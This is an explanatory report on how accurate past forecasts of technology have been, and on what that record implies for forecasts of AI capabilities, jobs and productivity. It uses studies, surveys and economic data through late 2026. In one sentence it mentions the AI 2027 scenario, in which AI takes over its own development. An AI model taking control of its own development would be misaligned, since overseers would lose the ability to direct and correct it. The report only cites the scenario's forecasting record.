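The forecasts of quantitative trends come from three documents with very different results. A NASA report on the future of space got 19 of 28 forecasts right, the United Nations got 17 of 40 right on urban and rural populations, and the UN's food agency got 2 of 10 right on agriculture. Without the NASA report, the hit rate falls from 48% to about 37%, the same as for models.

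Methods also differ in what they can forecast. An analyst can extend a trend only for something that already has a history, such as the size of a city. An expert panel can also consider machines that nobody has built. Its forecasts may fail more often because they are more ambitious.

Other expert panels have done much better than RAND's. In 1981 a panel predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, according to Kott and Perconti. Coin tosses would do that well only about one time in twenty. Kott and Perconti also cite TechCast, a project that asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. TechCast checked its own forecasts and found average errors of one to three years at a ten-year horizon.

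In earlier work for the US Defense Department, the same research group found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when (Fye et al., 2013, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*). In the 2018 sample, experts were worst at both. Only about a third of the events the RAND panel predicted had happened, compared with about two-thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends. Whether the 2013 pattern holds therefore depends on which experts researchers study.

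Some other evidence suggests that judgement can make a good calculation worse. Mullins cites a 1983 experiment by Robert Carbone and colleagues, in which experts who reviewed and adjusted statistical forecasts made them less accurate. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, found that averaging experts' separate opinions works better than having them agree on a forecast.

### How far can the 2018 figures be trusted?

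Mullins's figures don't show that expert panels beat random guessing, although Mullins concluded that every method does. The panels' hit rate was 17% after extreme errors were removed, compared with 21% for random guessing. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing. It didn't show this for the panels, perhaps because there were too few forecasts, but that result isn't evidence that they were better.

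The researchers could not verify about 325 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess, mostly because they lacked time or good data. The 152 successes are 35% of the forecasts they did check. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unchecked forecast failed and 63% if every one succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts about things that agencies measure regularly are easier to check and may also be easier to get right, so the 35% figure may be too high.

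Some of the scoring was also odd, because Mullins treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1967 forecast about the labor force in 2000 counts as a 32-year miss because the predicted condition was already met in 1968. A forecaster who expected it to hold in 2000 might fairly have claimed a success.

Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, was also unconvinced by it. In its report *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results and found the random-guess benchmark unpersuasive. That benchmark treats every year as equally likely, which is unrealistic for events such as a city reaching ten million people.

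Fewer than a third of the 435 forecasts were about technology of any kind, and only some of those involved computers, so they are limited evidence about computerization. Mullins also tried to predict a forecast's accuracy from its method, subject, horizon and origin, but no combination of these worked.

### Do longer forecasts do worse?

The earlier Defense Department work covered only technology. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the researchers had checked 1,055 forecasts by 2012, and short-range forecasts had done better than longer ones. Fye et al. reported hit rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. But in the 2018 study, hit rates differed little by horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years.

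Both results can be true because the studies covered different horizons and different documents. The 2018 study has no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it can't show whether accuracy falls between, for example, two years and nine. It also has only 47 ten-year forecasts, too few to reveal a modest decline at longer horizons.

This doesn't explain why 14% of long-range forecasts succeeded in one study and more than 30% in the other. The 2018 study included population forecasts, which are easier because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. But 37% of its technology forecasts succeeded too. The choice of documents probably matters more. Two NASA reports contained 65 of the forecasts and 34 of the successes. If all of those were about technology, only 21% of the other technology forecasts succeeded (13 of 63), which is much closer to the earlier study's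 14%.

The 30% margin also makes some loss of accuracy at longer horizons harder to see. The margin grows with the horizon, so a random guess is more likely to count as correct when the date is further away.

| Horizon | Margin | Chance that a random guess passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | ±3 years | 12% |
| 20 years | ±6 years | 22% |
| 30 years | ±9 years | 32% |

At ten years, the forecasters' hit rate was 34%, almost three times the rate for guessing. Beyond 20 years it was 36%, only slightly above the average of about 31% for random guesses. By this imperfect benchmark, their skill fell sharply at longer horizons even though their hit rate barely changed. The earlier study used the same margin, but its hit rate fell with the horizon.

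Forecasts about politics suggest that how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead also depends on the forecaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts hundreds of questions about politics and economics, and their accuracy declined towards chance at three to five years. Open Philanthropy notes that the decline was smaller than people often suggest. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, ordinary participants did no better than chance about a year before the answer was known. The "superforecasters", a group chosen for their good results, did much better than chance then and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Neither project has shown how well such people would forecast developments in computing 20 years ahead.

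### Futurists

Professional futurists have a poor record when other people score their predictions. Luu graded old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, though many were too vague or too distant to score. Of the predictions he could score, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%.

Futurists and their supporters report far higher scores. Hines, a professional futurist, found that he and his colleagues had been about 67% accurate. Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu arrived at 7% by checking a list that these supporters cited for the 86% figure.

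Luu is a severe grader, though, and a futurist's hit rate means little unless the reader knows who scored the predictions and how. Others have been kinder to Kurzweil. For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess the predictions in one of his books, and called the results surprisingly good but Kurzweil's self-assessment very inaccurate.

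Kurzweil relied on trends but did not match the good results of trend analysis, because he often assumed a trend would speed up. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu points out that it was rising by only about 0.2 years annually in the United States and was not accelerating. Extending the measured rate would have given a much better forecast.

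Luu found that forecasters who knew their subject in detail and had learned from their mistakes did better. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got about half of his predictions right. But Luu admits that he chose these better forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims, which shows how easily a cautious forecaster can achieve a high hit rate.

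### Experts and the date of human-level AI

The widely repeated finding that experts' predictions of when machines would match human intelligence were indistinguishable from those of non-experts rested on a mistake. It came from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which collected 95 such predictions. Armstrong and Sotala repeated the claim in their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh.

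Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently treated the 62 predictions whose method was recorded as "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Several people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, attributed it to a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

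When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the person's occupation, the groups did differ.

| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | Expected it after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The samples are very small, and the table shows only that the groups disagreed, not which was more accurate. People who think human-level AI is close are probably more likely to work on it, so the first group's optimism may be a reason they chose the job rather than a result of what they learned there.

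Armstrong and colleagues give one example of an outsider who did better than the experts. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, were the best-qualified people available, but their predictions of rapid progress were wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized the field in the 1960s, foresaw many of its difficulties. However, nobody could have known in advance to trust him, and one example can't show that outsiders generally forecast better.

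### Comparing the records

Types of forecaster can be compared most fairly when they all forecast the same quantity, which seldom happens. It did happen for the number of American robots in 1990, which two independent economists forecast more accurately than the robot industry and its investment analysts did. Market analysts' forecasts for ERP software and online shopping were also too high. Selling a product or advising its investors may encourage optimism, but the independent economists also forecast too many robots.

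In the table, evidence counts as strong if it comes from repeated evaluations with benchmarks, moderate if from several sources that agree, and weak if from a single source or from sources that conflict.

| | Record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster** | | |
| Official statisticians | Good on broad groups of jobs, barely better than simple benchmarks on single occupations | Strong |
| Vendors and market analysts | Often much too high on sales and adoption | Moderate, but from selected cases |
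| Technical experts | Little or no better than others in Wise's sample; no valid test on AI dates | Weak |
| Professional futurists | 3–10% when Luu scored them, 67–86% when they or their supporters did | Weak |
| **Method** | | |
| Quantitative trends | 48%, or about 37% without one NASA report | Moderate |
| Models | 38% | Weak |
| Scenarios | 30% | Weak |
| Expert panels | 16% for RAND, 72% for mental health care | Weak |
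| **Horizon** | | |
| Up to 10 years | 34–39% | Moderate |
| More than 10 years | 14% in one study, 33–36% in another | Weak on the hit rate, moderate on the loss of skill |
| **Subject** | | |
| Computers and information technology | More accurate than other technologies | Moderate |
| Effects of technology | Less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself | Moderate, but little of it about computers |

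## What does this record say about forecasts of AI's effects?

The record of computerization is a good reason to doubt that AI will change jobs and economic growth as fast as the boldest forecasters predict, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI itself will improve. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress. The large effects that some of them expected on jobs and growth have not appeared, though most of those forecasts are for 2030 or later.

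### Were forecasts of AI's abilities too slow?

AI's reputation for hype comes mainly from its early years. Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–73, when Simon made his forecasts. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994. Many specialists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

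Recent forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake, underestimating AI's progress. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Both AI experts and superforecasters systematically predicted scores that were too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

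In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
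| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These participants were too optimistic about at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions that had come due, individual participants did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

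One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores survey forecasts from 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
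| SWE-Bench Verified, real programming faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

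The largest errors were about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Even these enthusiasts underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, and they expected three times as much public concern as there was. Some of those who forecast the most concern had expected AI to hurt the job market.

Forecasts made in the past 18 months have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The research group METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can finish 80% of the time. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

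The same panel had been asked in 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The experts had correctly thought success by 2040 more likely than not, but if their 60% was spread evenly over 15 years, they gave it only about a 4% chance in any one year.

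Not all forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI that takes over its own development within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario and found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at $20 billion against $18 billion. But the company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted.

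### The main forecasts for jobs and growth

In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the bank's matching forecast that world output would be 7% higher after ten years than without AI. The ten years start only when AI is in wide use, so they can't end before 2033 and have no fixed end date.

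The economist Daron Acemoglu arrived at a far smaller number in 2024. His estimate multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will take on by the average saving on that work:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, so it would reach 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all work.
3. It would save about 27% of the labor cost of that work. Labor makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14%.
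4. Total factor productivity would therefore rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%, over the whole decade.

*GAGI* (2026) quotes Acemoglu's range as 0.53–0.66% for total factor productivity and 0.93–1.16% for GDP. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got very different results. Their estimates run from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's annual rate. As with Leontief and Duchin's forecast of clerical jobs, the assumptions affect the result much more than the equation does. If AI could affect 40% of tasks, firms used it for half of them and it saved 40% of the labor cost, Acemoglu's formula would give more than 4% instead of 0.66%.

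In the best-known warning about jobs, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% (IT之家, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the window as one to five years, which is 2026 to 2030 when counted from the original warning. The forecast should be scored from May 2025, because it could never fail if the five years started again with each retelling.

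*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, while government agencies and private forecasters expect about 2%. The economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that case, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%, and attributed about half of that drop, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

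Studies give different explanations for why these forecasts vary so much. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that they differed in what they expected of the technology itself, with 91% of staff and 39% of adults expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two results are compatible, since economists may disagree with one another mainly about AI's economic effects, while Anthropic's staff and the public disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

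| Forecast | Claim | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 10–20% unemployment; half of entry-level office jobs gone | 2026–30 | Open, but not fulfilled at the early end |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' median | GDP growth of 2.5% | 2030 | Open |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labor productivity growth up 1.5 points a year | 2033 or later | Open |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity up by at most 0.66% | 2034 | Open |

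Two newer publications are hard to score. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, GDP grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed. Almost any outcome would fall between those two. In July 2026, hundreds of economists signed an open letter warning that AI could put many people out of work (ABC7 San Francisco, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). Like the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964, the letter is more a call for action than a forecast.

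### What has happened so far

AI has spread quickly among workers and more slowly among firms. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs, according to figures from a regular survey cited in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). That was seven years after GPT-2, an early language model. Workplace computer use took sixteen years from the first mass-market PCs to reach the same share. The Census Bureau found that 24% of businesses with employees used AI in October 2026, up from 17% eleven months earlier.

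Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

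American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's report on that month's figures, up from 3.6% when ChatGPT appeared four years earlier. About ten million more people would have to be out of work for unemployment to reach the bottom of Amodei's range by 2030. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. In October the Yale Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

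Employment in some occupations has begun to lag behind overall employment. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) follows 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2% from May 2024 to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. If they had kept pace, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Losses were steeper among customer service representatives and some secretaries, but fast growth in the number of medical secretaries partly offset them in the group's total.

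The evidence on young workers comes closest to what Amodei described. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, and they revised the estimate to 16% in a later version of the study. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark that had little to do with whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused at least part of the decline. A related forecast can be checked soon. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the share of beginners among new hires at 15 top technology companies to stay near its current low in 2026.

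Exposure to AI alone has not predicted losses. Broady, Dunson and Barr found in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026) that the occupations where AI was most applicable gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. Occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as high or moderate risk did worse than those they had rated as low risk.

Productivity is growing faster than before the pandemic, but AI is probably not the main reason. Output per hour rose by 2.3% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous twelve years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. Adding Goldman Sachs's forecast to the earlier 1.5% implies growth of about 3%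 a year, the rate that computers and all other sources together produced between 1995 and 2004.

One quarter of productivity growth is weak evidence for or against a forecast of AI's effects. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate for that quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%. A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised it to 4.9%. Productivity grew 2.4% over the whole year.

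So far, AI's clearest effect on the economy has come from building it, not using it. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed in late November 2026 thought the next American recession would most likely begin in 2029 or later, and that the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

### Why job losses may appear before job creation

Early employment figures could lead forecasters to overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on jobs. Esposito and Zhang argue that a new technology first reduces the work needed at existing firms, which payroll statistics record at once, while the new products and firms it makes possible take years to create jobs. Both work for micro1, an AI company, so they have some interest in a reassuring answer.

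Their historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. These figures would look much the same without computers, though, since a firm in its first year can only add jobs.

Comparing industries is more informative. Esposito and Zhang used patents from the 1980s to measure how exposed each industry was to automation. By 1982, older firms in an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had lost jobs equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, relative to the average industry. New firms had replaced less than one percentage point of that. These early losses are well established. By 1998 the loss was larger and new firms seemed to have made up almost two-thirds of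 it, but the margin of error was bigger than the estimate, so the later recovery is not well established.

In one model of AI, existing products need time to find more customers. If AI suddenly became 50% more efficient in this model, paid hours would fall by 4.6% at once and recover in about three years. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, hours would fall by at most 0.23% and recover in about seven years.

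Payroll data up to early 2026 show no larger job losses in industries more exposed to language models. This rules out a sudden shock, but the data can't distinguish a gradual one from no effect, because a dip of 0.23% is too small to detect. The low unemployment of 2026 is therefore evidence against a sudden shock but almost no evidence about a gradual one.

### The argument from history

Many economists discount forecasts of rapid change because of what happened with earlier technologies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the Karger survey, some of them cite the decades between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the gains in productivity. Their argument has three steps:

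1. Earlier technologies affected jobs and growth later than forecast, because firms had to reorganize first.
2. AI faces the same delay.
3. Forecasts of fast disruption should therefore be discounted.

Reorganization caused only some of the earlier delays. It explains why ERP systems took years to pay off and why electric motors did little for factories until manufacturers changed the layout. But American firms bought few robots in the 1980s mainly because workers were cheaper, and machine translation was late because nobody knew how to do it. The mass unemployment that mainframes were forecast to cause never came, because demand grew. Brynjolfsson and Hitt did find that computers paid off for firms far more over several years than over one. This supports a delay in productivity gains but not a general law that also covers jobs.

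ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes a much stronger claim from the same history. It holds that technological disruption "has no real bearing on total employment", because outside recessions the number of jobs will always equal the number of workers. The record of the past 75 years is consistent with this for the economy as a whole. But the claim would still be true if millions of people gave up looking for work, because they would no longer count as workers. The economists in Karger's survey expect this to happen if AI progresses rapidly.

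The best reason to doubt that AI will face the same delay is that it may do some of the reorganizing itself. Most of the money in a typical ERP project went to consultants, who mapped how the firm worked and fitted the software to it. Unlike earlier office machines, AI agents can already help with this work by reading a firm's documents, writing the code that links its systems and drafting new procedures.

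AI is getting better at whole jobs as well as at tests. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

A rise like that can abruptly make AI worth paying for. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 to run and $100 to check, and the client pays the freelancer whenever the AI fails. The average cost per project is then $120 plus the failure rate times $500. At a success rate of 2.5%, that comes to $608, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3% it is $414, and at 90% it would be $170. AI saves money only when the success rate exceeds 24%, so years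 of rapid improvement could have had no effect on freelancers until 2026.

The main reply is that a freelance project starts with a written brief and ends with a file, whereas most of the trouble with ERP was over how departments should work together, which managers had to settle among themselves. Hershey's candy sat in warehouses because staff and systems were not ready. AI can draft a new organization chart, but someone with authority has to impose it. Results inside companies so far support this reply. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as the year before, even though the models had improved enormously in between. Weak results at this stage are consistent with the J-curve, but also with a technology that never pays off for most firms.

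**Should forecasts of fast disruption be discounted?** A discount makes sense only for forecasts of what effects AI's use will have, since forecasters of mainframes, office computers and the internet all went wrong in predicting the effects of use. Despite AI's history of hype, capability forecasts made since 2021 have more often been too low than too high, and AI companies' revenue, a rough measure of adoption, exceeded even enthusiasts' forecasts. Lists of what AI can do also go out of date quickly. The theoretical ratings behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' new exposure categories assume AI no better than that of mid-2023.

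The sample of past forecasts about timing is also small. Suppose five earlier waves of computerization all had their effects later than forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next one will also be late at (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 86%. The waves overlapped and mostly hit the same country, so they may be worth only two independent cases, which lowers the chance to 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. There are also exceptions, such as large firms cutting their middle managers at about the time Leavitt and Whisler had predicted. Based on this record, a slow effect is more likely than a fast one, but the chance of a fast one is still something like one in four, which is high for a government that has to plan for unemployment.

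### Widening a range with past errors

A forecaster can use past errors to adjust a range instead of arguing about whether AI is different. For example, Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment implies a rise of 6 to 16 percentage points from 4.0%. To work out the adjustment, the forecaster finds earlier predictions that computers would raise unemployment and divides the actual rise by the forecast rise.

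| Earlier forecast | Forecast rise, in points | Actual rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1950, for the US by 1960–70 | About 20 | None | 0 |
| Jenkins and Sherman, 1979, for the UK by 1990 | 19.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Barron and Curnow, 1979, for the UK by 1990 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| University of Warwick, 1978, for the UK by 1982 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the bottom of the new range by the lowest ratio and the top by the highest gives a rise of 0 to 19 points, which widens the forecast range for unemployment from 10–20% to 4–23%. The central forecast changes even more. The middle of Amodei's range is a rise of 11 points, and multiplying it by the median ratio of 0.15 gives a rise of about 1.7 points, to a little under 6%. That is close to the 6% that economists in Karger's survey expected if AI progresses rapidly.

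Four forecasts are far too few for a reliable correction. Three of them are British and were made within two years of each other, and the one that came true did so because of a recession. All four are also among the forecasts that people remembered. Collecting every published unemployment forecast from those decades, including the unremarkable ones, would give a more trustworthy central estimate and probably a narrower range.
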